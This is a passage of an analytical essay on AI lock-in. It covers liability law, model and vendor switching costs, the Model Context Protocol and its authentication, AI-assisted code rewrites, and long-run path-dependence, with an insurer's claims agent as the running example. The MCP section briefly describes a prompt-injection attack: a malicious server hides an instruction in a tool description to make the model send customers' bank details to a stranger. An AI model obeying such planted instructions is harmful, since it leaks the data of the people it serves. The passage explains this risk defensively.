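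It seems safer for legislators to decide early who can be held liable and who has to prove what. They know less about how much harm AI systems will do, so immunities and caps on compensation should probably wait, or at least adjust automatically. The EU directive mostly follows this pattern. It specifies who can be held liable, eases the burden of proof, sets no overall limit on compensation, and requires the Commission to review the directive by the end of 2030.

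### Which layer will last longest?

Statutes are the most likely to last, especially the EU directive. Its predecessor dates from 1985 (European Commission, *Liability for defective products*) and governed product claims for 41 years with only one significant amendment. The periods in the table are rough guesses based on this record and the older cases.

| What might persist | Shaping window | Persistence |
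| --- | --- | --- |
| Liability caps based on a year's fees | Each renewal for large customers, nearly closed for small ones | Ten years or more as an industry habit, since it is older than AI |
| Missing performance warranties | The next two or three years | Three to seven years |
| AI exclusions in general liability insurance | One or two more renewals | Twenty years or more |
| The company using the AI answers to its customers | Nearly closed | Several decades |
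| Whether victims can sue the vendor in the United States | Three to six years, until appeal courts rule | Several decades, unless Congress intervenes |
| EU product liability for software | Mostly closed until the 2030 review | Twenty to forty years |
| Federal pre-emption of state AI laws | The Congress that begins in January 2027 | Ten years or more if it passes, even with an expiry date |

The insurer can influence only the first two rows directly. At its next renewal, it could ask for a higher cap on losses from one repeated error, which are the most likely to exceed a year's fees. A vendor with many similar customers may refuse, because the update that caused the error would have reached all of them in the same week.

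## How hard is it to leave an AI vendor or a technical standard?

A company can usually change the model inside a working AI system in weeks, but changing the protocol that connects the system to other software can take years, because one company can't do it alone. A company's own tests, instructions and habits can also make switching vendors expensive, even when the new vendor's model is cheap.

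The insurer's claims agent has four layers. The model reads the claim and decides what to do. The harness is the software that gives the model instructions and controls which tools it can use. A protocol carries requests between the harness and the insurer's databases. The last layer is what the insurer has built or learned itself, such as a set of test claims and its employees' sense of when the agent is likely to be wrong.

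| Layer | What changing it involves | Who has to agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Running the tests again and rewriting instructions that suited the old model | The insurer, if its harness accepts other models |
| Harness | Rebuilding permissions, approval rules and logs | The insurer, or the vendor that supplies the harness |
| Protocol | New software at both ends of every connection | Everyone who runs a system the agent uses |
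| The insurer's own data and habits | Moving records, adapting the tests and retraining people | Several of the insurer's departments |

Vendors often sell the first two layers together, so an insurer that wants to replace the model may have to replace the harness too. The technology news site VentureBeat argues that a model is easier to replace than an agent runtime, the service that keeps an agent running and tracks its work.

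### Replacing the model

*Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an October VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Asked whether their company had replaced the model in a production system in the past year while keeping the application around it, 47% said yes. Of those, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, including 36% who said it took more than a month. Only 13% said it took almost no effort.

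The new model did at least as well as the old one in 55% of these cases. In the other 45%, either performance fell and the company had to rework the application, or the company went back to the old model.

These percentages are rough. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports that June's survey on AI agents, in the same series, had 101 self-selected respondents. If October's was about that size, only around 47 people described a swap, and the 70% would have a margin of error of about 13 points even in a random sample. The figures also leave out companies that looked at the work involved and decided not to swap, so they may understate how hard swapping is for a typical company.

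VentureBeat didn't ask what the engineers had to rework, but Marshall's interviews suggest some answers. PayPal had fine-tuned a model (trained it further on the company's own examples). That training doesn't carry over to a replacement, so PayPal would have to repeat it for each new model and has decided to fine-tune less. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of Box, says that engineers tailor their software to the model they start with, and that a newer model may behave differently. Kus expects the choice of harness to affect results more than the choice among leading models.

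Whether changing models is worthwhile depends largely on the size of the customer. Anthropic priced its latest Fable model 20% below the version it replaced. Suppose the insurer could save 20% by changing models, and the change would take two engineers four weeks at $4,000 each a week, or $32,000. If its agent decides 104,000 small claims a year and the current model costs 50 cents a claim, the insurer would save $10,400 a year and need about three years to recover the cost. An insurer with ten times as many claims would recover it in less than four months. The smaller insurer may therefore be locked in to a model that the larger one can afford to leave.

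Data from Vercel, whose gateway gives developers access to many vendors' models, seem to show much faster change. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports a half-life of six weeks for models on that gateway. If individual systems changed models at that rate, fewer than one in 300 would still be using the same model after a year. But only about half the companies in VentureBeat's survey had replaced even one model in a year.

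Both findings could be right. Developers use a gateway partly because they want to be able to switch, and a few very active developers can account for much of the traffic. New projects also start on new models, which lowers the average age of the models in use even if no existing project switches. The insurer is probably more like the companies in the survey than like Vercel's customers.

Customers can leave an AI model without leaving its vendor. Tunguz, an investor, finds that at most about 40% of a model's customers still use it after five months, while software companies keep roughly 90% of theirs. But some of the customers who left may have moved to the same vendor's next model. They often have a newer model to move to, since Epoch AI finds that no model since GPT-4 has led Epoch's capability index for much more than three months.

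### Does using several vendors help?

*Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, a Fortune commentary (Messer, 2026), reports that the share of companies using three or more model families rose from 68% to 81%. The figures come from a survey of 100 executives at very large companies, which Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) commissioned for the investment firm a16z and reported in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*. a16z owns part of OpenAI. The participants weren't a random sample and may come from companies that are ahead in using AI. The 81% also includes companies that were only testing a third family.

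A company can use three vendors and still be unable to leave any of them. An insurer, for example, might use one vendor's model for claims, another's for programming and a third's for answering customers. If each application suits only its own model, the insurer depends on three vendors instead of one. Leaving is easier if a second model has already passed the tests for the same job.

Wang and colleagues think switching costs are rising. They find that many OpenAI customers still use its older models, often because they adopted them early and the models work well enough. Almost two thirds of the executives also said they prefer products from their existing suppliers where available.

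Still, dealing with several vendors probably helps some. The insurer's lawyers will already have approved the second contract, and its programmers will know how the other model behaves. This could save weeks in an emergency, but the insurer would still have to test the claims agent again.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026 some customers suddenly lost access to two AI models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. In Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser explain that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 came back only for approved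 American organisations, according to ITECS's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

This natural test is useful because customers didn't choose when to leave, but it was mild. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working. The connections between those models and customers' tools also kept working, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*.

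Customers had taken up Fable 5 quickly. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026) reports that over its first four days the model received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. When Fable 5 disappeared, customers didn't leave Anthropic in large numbers. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway was 61% in June, down from 65% in May but about the same as in April.

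*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog's study of traffic on OpenRouter, a similar service, gives a gloomier account. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic fell from 20.7% in the week Fable 5 came out to 17.6% in the last full week of June, while the Chinese GLM models reached 6.7%. The blog interprets this as customers leaving Anthropic for GLM, but a much cheaper GLM model came out on June 16 and would have gained users anyway.

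The comparison also starts from an unusually good week for Anthropic. Its share was 19.1% the week before, and total traffic was growing. By the blog's figures, Anthropic handled about 4.6 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that vendors charge for) in the first week of June and 5.6 trillion in the last. The most likely explanation is that most customers went back to the Anthropic model they had been using a few days earlier, though these totals don't track individual customers.

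Many customers didn't return to Fable 5 once they could. Willison (2026) cites billing data from the company-card firm Ramp, in which Fable 5 made up 8.0% of July's spending on Anthropic models and Opus 4.8 made up 28.0%. Willison thinks Fable 5's price explains this. Anthropic had also capped weekly usage when it brought Fable 5 back, and some coding tasks went to Opus 4.8 instead.

Losing a whole vendor after two years would be much harder. *First Take*, a note from the research firm Gartner (Mesaglio, D'Hoinne and colleagues, 2026), warns that some work may have to go back to people if no other model can do it, and advises companies to keep some employees able to do critical tasks by hand. An insurer that no longer has anyone who can decide small claims couldn't hand that work back. The note adds that most contracts don't anticipate a government suspending a model, so the insurer might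 not know whether it still had to pay the vendor.

Upgrading can also bring unwanted terms. Mesaglio and colleagues report that Anthropic required 30-day data retention for both new models, even for customers who had already negotiated zero retention. Those customers had to accept the change or stay on an older model.

### How the Model Context Protocol works

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI systems to data and tools. A program called a server sits in front of each tool, and a client inside the harness talks to it. If the insurer used MCP, its agent would look up a policy in this way:

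1. The client contacts the policy database's server, and the two agree on which version of the protocol to use.
2. The client asks what the server can do. The server returns a list of tools, with a description of each and the information it needs.
3. The harness passes this list to the model, which asks to look up the customer's policy.
4. The client sends the request. The server finds the policy and sends back the text.
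5. The harness gives the text to the model, which continues with the claim.

The model never contacts the database directly, so the insurer can change models without touching the server. MCP saves more work as the number of systems grows. Suppose the insurer has three agents from different vendors, and each needs to reach the same 40 systems. That would take 120 separate connections without a shared protocol, but with MCP it takes 40 servers and three clients, and the vendors usually supply the clients. Replacing one agent may then require writing no new connections instead of 40.

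OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025, and Google said in April that it would support it. Their support mattered a lot because a protocol that worked only with Anthropic's models would have tied customers to Anthropic. By December 2025, Anthropic was reporting more than 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's main software kits and over 10,000 active public servers. Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated systems may download the same kit many times a day.

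Docker found in a survey that 85% of teams knew the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but most reported problems with security, configuration or management that kept them from using it at scale. Docker sells software for running MCP servers, so it has a commercial interest in these problems. Even so, the survey suggests that many companies haven't yet built much on MCP and could still leave it fairly easily.

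That December, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which looks after many open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the new foundation, with support from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Vendors can now build on MCP without having to trust a competitor to keep it open. The move probably also makes MCP harder to displace, because the companies most able to launch a rival now help to run it.

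### Authentication came later

The first version of MCP had no standard way for a server to check who was contacting it. This mattered less for the many early servers that ran on the user's own computer, where only the user's programs could reach them. But developers soon put servers on the internet, and each developer had to invent a login system or do without one.

A March 2025 revision added a standard method based on OAuth, the system that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. It called for each MCP server to issue its own access tokens, which was awkward for companies that already had a central login system. A June revision let servers rely on a company's central login system instead. It also required clients to specify which server a token was for, so that a malicious server couldn't use the token elsewhere. A November revision made it easier for clients and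 servers with no earlier relationship to connect.

MCP therefore had a standard login method within four months of its release, and a much better one within a year. Existing servers didn't improve as quickly. In July 2025 the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers exposed to the internet and checked 119 of them by hand. All 119 showed their list of tools to anyone who asked. Authentication remained optional in the November version, so a developer could follow the standard without requiring a login.

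Logging in doesn't solve every problem, because a server can prove its identity and still hide an instruction in a tool's description, such as one telling the model to send customers' bank details to a stranger. The model may follow it, since it processes descriptions and instructions as the same kind of text. The insurer still has to decide which servers to trust.

### Other protocols and the standards bodies

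Some of MCP's apparent rivals do a different job. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, announced in April 2025, lets agents from different companies pass tasks to each other. The insurer's agent could use MCP to read a policy and Agent2Agent to ask a repair firm's agent for a quote. IBM merged its competing standard, the Agent Communication Protocol, into Google's later that year, after both had moved to the Linux Foundation.

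The similarly named Agent Client Protocol connects code editors to coding agents. In August, Vercel (2026) announced a single interface for running different vendors' harnesses, including any that support this protocol. If something similar spread to office agents, replacing a harness could become nearly as routine as replacing a model.

A more direct threat to MCP is that agents may not need it. An agent that can run commands on a computer can often use the same programs as a human engineer, or write a short program of its own. *What Claude Code Picks · Fable Edition* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) found that Claude Code chose to write custom code in 21.4% of cases with Fable 5, up from 11% with an older model. A protocol that saves programmers' time is less useful if programming takes very little work. But companies will probably still want a fixed point where they can check permissions and record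 what an agent did, which an MCP server provides.

Public standards bodies started later than the vendors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026, which encourages industry to write the standards and supports research on security and identity. That month NIST also proposed a project to test how existing identity standards, including OAuth, could identify which agent is acting and who authorised it. The results would help the insurer, whose logs name the agent but not the person who authorised it.

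The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the standards for email and much of the internet, is working mostly on standards that agents can share with other software. It maintains OAuth, which MCP's login system depends on, and in 2025 it set up a group on how automated programs can prove their identity to websites. Engineers have also submitted many drafts on communication between agents, which shows interest but not agreement, since anyone can submit a draft.

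Neither body seems likely to replace MCP with its own design. Their work on identity and permission could still matter more than a replacement would, because companies will find those parts hardest to add after they have connected thousands of systems.

### What happened to email

Email shows how long it can take to add a missing feature to an established standard. The standard for sending email, SMTP, dates from 1982, when the network connected a few hundred computers, mostly at universities and government sites. The sending computer stated who the message was from, and the receiving computer had no way to check, so anyone could write to a bank's customers under the bank's name.

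By the time fraud and junk mail had made this a serious problem, far too many computers used SMTP for anyone to replace it. Engineers added checks on top instead:

- SPF, published in 2006, lets the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) list the computers that may send its mail.
- DKIM followed in 2007 and adds a digital signature, which the receiving computer can check.
- DMARC, first published in 2012, checks that the address the reader sees matches one of the other two. It also lets the domain's owner ask for messages that fail to be rejected.

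The additions work, but not perfectly. If someone forwards a message, SPF may fail because the forwarding computer isn't on the original domain's list. A mailing list that adds a line at the bottom can break the DKIM signature. A criminal can register a new domain and pass all the checks, because the checks show where a message came from, not whether the sender is honest.

The checks were also voluntary for many years, and senders who skipped them usually still got their mail delivered. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began to require all three from bulk senders, which Gmail defined as anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to its users. Google later reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users had fallen by 65%. The requirement came 42 years after SMTP was designed, and SMTP is still in use.

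MCP is in a better position to add authentication than email was. Its designers could borrow an existing login standard, and they started the work within months instead of decades. A few vendors also supply most of the clients. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed that their products would stop connecting to unauthenticated servers on the internet after a certain date, most developers would have to comply. No company had that much influence over email in its early years. Google and Yahoo had it by 2024 because so many people had moved their mail to a few large services.

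Vendors have a reason not to act alone, though, because their products become less useful when customers' tools stop working, and customers may blame the vendor. Google and Yahoo reduced this risk by announcing their rules together.

### Easier to leave the vendor, harder to leave the protocol

When many companies use the same protocol, each vendor becomes easier to replace, but the protocol itself becomes difficult to replace. With 40 servers and three clients, the insurer can change one agent without rebuilding its connections, but changing the protocol affects all 43 servers and clients. Some of the servers may belong to banks, repair firms and software suppliers, which won't rebuild them just because one insurer asks.

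An adapter between MCP and a successor would help, but it couldn't supply information that MCP doesn't carry. If the new protocol required proof of which employee had authorised a payment and MCP had no field for that proof, the adapter would have to leave the new field blank or refuse the request.

This is usually a good exchange for the insurer. A vendor can raise its prices or withdraw a model, while an open protocol has no owner who can charge for it. It becomes a bad exchange if a vendor adds features that work only with its own products. Messer, an entrepreneur who urges companies to own their harnesses, gives the example of Oracle. SQL is a public standard for querying databases, but Oracle also offered its own language, PL/SQL, which did more. Companies wrote decades of business rules in PL/SQL and then found that leaving Oracle meant rewriting them. An insurer could have the same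 problem if it relies on a vendor's private extensions to a standard protocol.

The estimates below are judgements based on this evidence and the older cases. Formal communication standards had half-lives of 25 years or more, but AI is changing faster and MCP is only two years old, so the range for MCP starts well below 25 years.

| What might persist | Shaping window | Persistence |
| --- | --- | --- |
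| One model in a production system | Stays open, usually at a cost of several weeks' work | Six months to two years, or until the vendor retires it |
| One vendor's harness | One to three years, while few tasks depend on it | Three to seven years |
| Tests, instructions and habits that suit one vendor | The first year after installation | Five to ten years |
| MCP as the usual way to connect agents to tools | One or two more years for a replacement, much longer for upgrades | Seven to twenty years, in changing versions |
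| MCP servers without proper authentication | Two or three years, before too many businesses depend on them | Five to fifteen years, or until the large vendors refuse to connect to them |

The insurer has the most direct control over the third row. It could keep its test claims and written guidance in ordinary files that any vendor's product can read, and run 100 claims a week through a second vendor's model without acting on the results. These runs would cost $2,600 a year at 50 cents a claim. If its main vendor suddenly withdrew a model, the insurer would already know how well the alternative worked.

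## Does AI make past choices easier or harder to undo?

AI has made software much cheaper to rewrite, which weakens one of the main causes of lock-in. It has done far less to help with renegotiating contracts, changing laws or persuading people to give up something they profit from. AI may also make some choices harder to undo, because models tend to recommend what is already popular and because faster adoption leaves less time to change course.

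### A rewrite nobody would have paid for

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript. Jarred Sumner began building it in 2021 in Zig, a programming language in which programmers manage memory themselves. As Bun grew, mistakes in managing memory caused leaks and crashes. Another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes before a program runs, but Bun already had 535,496 lines of Zig.

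Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to convert it from Zig to Rust. They couldn't have fixed bugs or added features during that time, so the realistic alternative was to stay with Zig and keep fixing crashes one at a time. Bun was locked in to Zig in the sense used here, because its creator knew of a better option but wouldn't give up a year of other work to switch.

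In May 2026, Sumner ran up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude model at once and converted Bun in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, the manual rewrite would have cost $750,000, so AI cut the cost by just over three quarters and, probably more importantly, the time by about 97%. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and has an interest in the result, but the new version seems to work. Willison (2026) noted in July that Claude Code had been running on it since a June 17 release and that few users had noticed.

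GitHub's rewrite of the software behind its Copilot agent was slower and less disruptive. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that it took about three and a half months and produced over 800,000 lines of Rust. The AI bill was around $120,000, and the lead engineer, Stephen Toub, spent roughly three weeks on the rewrite. He thinks a whole team would once have needed a year or two. GitHub replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the rewrite, so it never had to stop work or switch everything over on one day.

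Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded from Bun's move to Rust that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN, and they're increasingly not so". Hashimoto pointed out that this is also bad news for Rust, because Bun could leave it just as quickly.

### Checking against the original

AI agents are well suited to rewriting software because the old program shows what the new one should do. Bun's test suite had more than a million checks and was written in a language that didn't depend on Zig, so Sumner could run it on both versions. One copy of Claude translated each file and two others looked for faults in the result. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on all six types of computer.

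A copy is easiest to check when it has to be identical to the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* describes a programmer using agents to reconstruct the source code of a 2009 Call of Duty game. So far, 83% of its functions match the original byte for byte, and a computer can confirm each match without human judgement.

Despite a million checks, the Bun rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, a translated instruction ran in the version that programmers test but was left out of the version users receive. In another, an agent left a temporary number in place, which lowered the limit on long filenames from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the lower limit.

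The problem is worse when customers of a live service rely on undocumented behaviour. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes converting the service most customers use to reach Claude to Rust. Claude wrote a first version of the new core in about a week. But Anthropic didn't have a complete definition of correct behaviour, so it checked the new service against the old one, with teams of agents tracking down the differences. The checking took months, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026).

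### An exact copy keeps the old practice

This way of checking can contribute to lock-in, because the new system passes by doing whatever the old one did. Suppose the insurer has agents rewrite its claims software and compares 10,000 decisions before and after. If all 10,000 match, the rewrite has succeeded, but it has also preserved every wrongful refusal among them. Sumner's agents similarly copied an old error from Zig into Rust, where it began to cause crashes.

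An insurer that wants different decisions can't treat its old ones as correct when it tests a replacement system. Someone has to work out which refusals were wrong, and that takes trained checkers and full records, which the insurer no longer has. If it keeps logs for only 30 days, it can test the replacement on only a month of claims, and if the logs leave out the text, it can't rerun even those.

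A company can check a new system without requiring it to match the old one exactly. Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, had a language model translate OpenAI's Codex from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python. They judged the result by its scores on public tests of coding agents and used the scores to guide improvements. This is encouraging for companies that feel tied to one vendor's harness, at least in fields with good public tests. Coding has many, but there is no obvious equivalent for processing an insurer's claims.

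### Old business systems

The evidence from older systems is less dramatic. Many banks, insurers and governments still keep their main records on mainframes, large computers whose software may be decades old. tianpan.co's *The Rewrite Is Cheap Now. Being Right Isn't* (2026) reports that the average cost of modernising a mainframe fell 21%, from $9.1 million in 2024 to $7.2 million in 2025, and attributes most of the fall to AI. The two years' projects may not have been alike, and agents have improved a lot since, but the figure is a reason not to generalise from Bun. If writing code is a quarter of the cost of a migration, making it free saves only 25%.

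The rest of the work of replacing a system is easy to underestimate. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system. Their data arrived intact, but the system began failing immediately, and many customers couldn't access their money. TSB didn't return to normal until December. It paid customers £32.7 million in compensation, and regulators later fined it £48.65 million. A review by the law firm Slaughter and May found that the bank's IT supplier had run important tests on only one of two data centres. Today's AI agents could have written more tests for TSB, but managers would still have had to postpone the move until the system passed them.

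In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, software engineering researcher Arie van Deursen discusses a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of one engineer converting a million lines of code in one month. He calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise legacy systems in months, and worries that company boards will wait for someone who can.

The prospect of a cheaper replacement can keep a poor practice going for longer, because waiting can make financial sense. Suppose replacing an old system costs $1 million today, the price falls by 40% a year, and the new system would save $150,000 a year. If the company waits a year, it loses $150,000 in savings but pays $400,000 less. It should wait a second year too, and replace the system when the price has reached $360,000. But the company will probably spend those two years connecting more things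 to the old system, so it may save less than expected.

### Models recommend what is already popular

AI may also strengthen lock-in through the advice it gives. Language models learn from existing code and documents, which contain far more about established tools than about new ones. *LLMs Love Python* (Twist et al., 2025) tested eight models on programming problems that could be solved in any language, and the models used Python for 90 to 97% of them. On new projects where speed mattered and Python was a poor fit, they still used it 58% of the time and never chose Rust. The models often recommended one language for a project and then used another, which suggests they choose more by default than by judging what suits the project. They also favoured well-known libraries (ready-made packages of code), even when a task didn't need them.

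These were older models, and their users could have named a different language. The preference works much like a default setting. It matters most when nobody gives an instruction, and Bun is a good example of how little it matters once somebody does. Newer models also don't always choose popular tools, and Claude Code now writes its own code more often than it used to.

In Arthur's model, such advice would add to increasing returns. Suppose each adoption of a protocol makes AI models more likely to recommend it, and that this adds as much value for the next adopter as all the other benefits of wider use. The increasing returns would then double, so an even contest would end four times as soon on average, and a better protocol would be more likely to lose. No one has measured how large this effect is for protocols or log settings. But if a hundred insurers ask the same model how long to keep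 their logs, they will probably get much the same answer, and their agreement will look like evidence that the answer is right.

### A loop between users and models

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this kind of agreement can reinforce itself. A model learns from what people write and influences what they think, and the next version learns from what they write afterwards. People treat the model as an independent source, although part of what it tells them is their own opinion.

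Qiu and colleagues worked out when this leads a whole group astray. Imagine an AI system and 100 people all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person gives the AI's opinion a tenth of the weight its confidence would deserve, and the AI does the same with each person's opinion. The AI's own view then comes back to it at a hundredth of its strength from each person (0.1 × 0.1), and at full strength from all 100 together. The AI mistakes this for new evidence. The general condition is:

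number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

Above 1, the echo grows faster than people can gather real evidence, and the model predicts that the group will become certain of a wrong answer. At or below 1, it predicts that the group will eventually find the right one. In a group of 100, even quite low trust is enough to exceed 1. But trust in any one opinion usually falls as a group grows, and the model leaves out other corrections, such as fact-checking and training that doesn't depend on human opinion.

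They also ran simulations in which 100 AI-generated characters repeatedly consulted an AI authority about political and social questions. The authority's only information was the characters' own beliefs, yet on all four topics their opinions converged towards one extreme. This shows that the loop can operate among copies of a small language model, but these may defer to authority more readily than people do.

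Qiu and colleagues analysed about 740,000 conversations between real users and ChatGPT models on a public website over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. The trend in variety turned downward at each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. But over the whole year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. When they followed the 1% most active users individually, all six measures suggested a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

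These results are suggestive at most. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why variety fell after the updates. A new version can attract different users or suit different tasks, and the range of topics can narrow without anyone adopting a false belief. The data also don't cover how companies deploy AI. If the loop affects those decisions, it would be strongest where companies have little evidence of their own, as with log retention, and weakest where customers or test results quickly show that the AI's advice was bad.

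### Does faster progress open the window or close it?

On November 20, 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If that pace continued for a year, the length would grow about tenfold.

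Rapid AI progress can end a practice by making it impractical. Asking a person to approve each command was reasonable when an agent worked for a few minutes, but for a job that would take a person several days, it could mean hundreds of interruptions. Rapid progress can also speed up adoption, so one option may become standard before anyone has had time to compare it with the others.

Which effect is stronger depends on how many organisations adopt before the technology changes enough to restart the contest. The table uses Arthur's evenly matched contest, which ends when one option leads by 20 adopters. It assumes that adopters arrive at a steady rate and each reset erases the leader's entire advantage.

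| Adoptions a month | Time between resets | Adoptions before a reset | Chance that one option has already won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 12 months | 120 | 14% |
| 40 | 12 months | 480 | 71% |
| 40 | 3 months | 120 | 14% |
| 10 | 3 months | 30 | Under 0.1% |

If AI progress makes adoption and resets both four times as frequent, the effects cancel out and the chance of early lock-in stays at 14%. Early lock-in becomes likely if only adoption speeds up, and almost never happens if only resets do.

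Agent settings and harnesses are probably closest to the third or fourth row, since vendors redesign them whenever models improve. Organisations also adopt new practices more slowly than models improve, because they need funding, training and approval. Contracts, insurance wording and laws are closer to the second row. Companies are already deploying agents, so they have to settle these terms quickly, but liability caps and statutes stay in force when models improve. Vendor standards are harder to place. A new generation of agents could make a protocol unnecessary, or it could arrive already supporting the leading one, in which case there is no reset.

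Even when the effects cancel out, people have less time to think. A contest that would have taken 40 months is over in ten. The procedures of regulators and standards bodies don't get four times faster, so more of these contests may finish before those bodies have taken a position.

### The costs that remain

Suppose that before coding agents, the insurer would have had to spend $500,000 to leave its current protocol. The figures here are invented to illustrate what happens when AI makes some parts of a change much cheaper than others.

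| Part of the change | Before coding agents | With coding agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewriting the connections | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Testing them | $150,000 | $75,000 |
| Getting banks, repair firms and suppliers to agree | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Total | $500,000 | $245,000 |

The total cost falls by half, which might be enough to make the insurer move. But getting other firms to agree now makes up 61% of the cost, up from 30%, so further improvements in coding would save very little. AI could reduce that part too if the other firms were holding back only because of the work of rebuilding their own connections.

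AI helps less when the other side doesn't want to change. An insurer's lawyers can use it to draft a higher liability cap in minutes and compare it with hundreds of other contracts, but the vendor's lawyers can reject the draft just as quickly, because the existing cap saves the vendor money. Similarly, cheaper technology wouldn't have been enough to replace Britain's small coal wagons while collieries owned them. A legislator can use AI to write a bill in an afternoon but still needs a majority to pass it, and companies that benefit from the present law can use the same tools to defend it.

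Using AI to rewrite software also creates a new dependency. Schieferdecker (2026) argues in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* that as AI takes over software production, control over the means of production becomes strategically important. The withdrawal of Fable in June was an early example. Gergely notes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that Bun used Fable for its rewrite. Bun had already finished, but a company halfway through a similar rewrite would have had to stop or continue with a weaker model. The insurer's freedom to leave its other suppliers may therefore depend on keeping access to at least one vendor of very capable models, and preferably two.

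## Could any of these practices become permanent?

Ordinary lock-in can't make a practice permanent, because it only makes change harder, and eventually someone will make the effort. A few researchers argue that advanced AI could enforce an institution's goals for millions of years. The insurer's settings are far too minor to contribute to that, but unchecked delegation conceivably could if governments adopted it for policing, defence and elections.

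The economist Robin Hanson suggested in *Long Legacies* that standards such as the Windows operating system might conceivably last for trillions of years. A reader pointed out in reply that something hard to change has a low chance of changing in any one year, but the chance that it changes eventually approaches certainty over enough years. Even with a 1% yearly risk of replacement, only about one practice in 23,000 would be left after a thousand years. For a practice to last indefinitely, its yearly risk would have to keep falling towards zero.

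### MacAskill's case

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, answers the objection that the effects of anything people do today will fade away over very long periods. People who make this objection usually treat human extinction as the only exception, but MacAskill thinks there are others.

MacAskill finds "lock-in" an awkward term because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. A ruler who could change a society's laws but never wants to would keep them in place just as effectively. MacAskill therefore prefers "persistent path-dependence", which applies to an effect that could easily not have happened, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good the future is likely to be. The QWERTY keyboard layout arguably meets the first condition, but it has lasted only about 150 years and makes almost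 no difference to how good the future will be.

An event can meet all three conditions even if nothing visible stays the same. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes dominant after somebody builds superintelligent AI. Either country's government might change greatly afterwards, but the long-run future could still depend on which country became dominant.

MacAskill lists several developments that could have effects this lasting. Most depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can do all the relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any person.

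| Development | What limits persistence today | What would change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Institutions enforced by AGI | Officials reinterpret rules or stop enforcing them | AI systems enforce the original rules |
| Immortality | Rulers die | Digital minds, or people who no longer age, could rule indefinitely |
| Designed beings | New generations disagree with their parents | Designers choose what new minds want |
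| Self-modification | People change their minds | People could fix their own beliefs permanently |
| Very advanced technology | Inventions and mistakes upset existing powers | Little remains to invent, and AI predicts most problems |
| Concentrated power | Rivals compete and invade | One country or alliance dominates |
| Strong defences, especially in space | Conquest moves borders | Whoever first claims a star system can keep it |

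These developments don't all have to arrive at once. MacAskill imagines a world government that can probably hold power for 10 years, uses those years to secure another 20, and then uses those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". The government can last indefinitely only if its risk of losing power falls fast enough from one period to the next. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first period. If it stays at 10%, the government has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods and is certain to fall eventually. If it halves each period, the government has an 81% chance of never losing power.

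Overall, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds. The variance would fall by a third if events this century shifted those odds to about 79 to 21. It would also fall by a third on average if this century had a one-in-three chance of settling the outcome completely and a two-in-three chance of settling nothing. So the estimate doesn't have to mean a one-in-three chance of total lock-in.

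MacAskill thinks most of the reduction will come from something other than extinction or AI taking control from people. He offers the figure as a personal view and doesn't derive it, and it depends on how soon AI transforms everything else. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, he puts the chance of an "intelligence explosion" starting within ten years at over one in three.

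### How an institution could keep its goals

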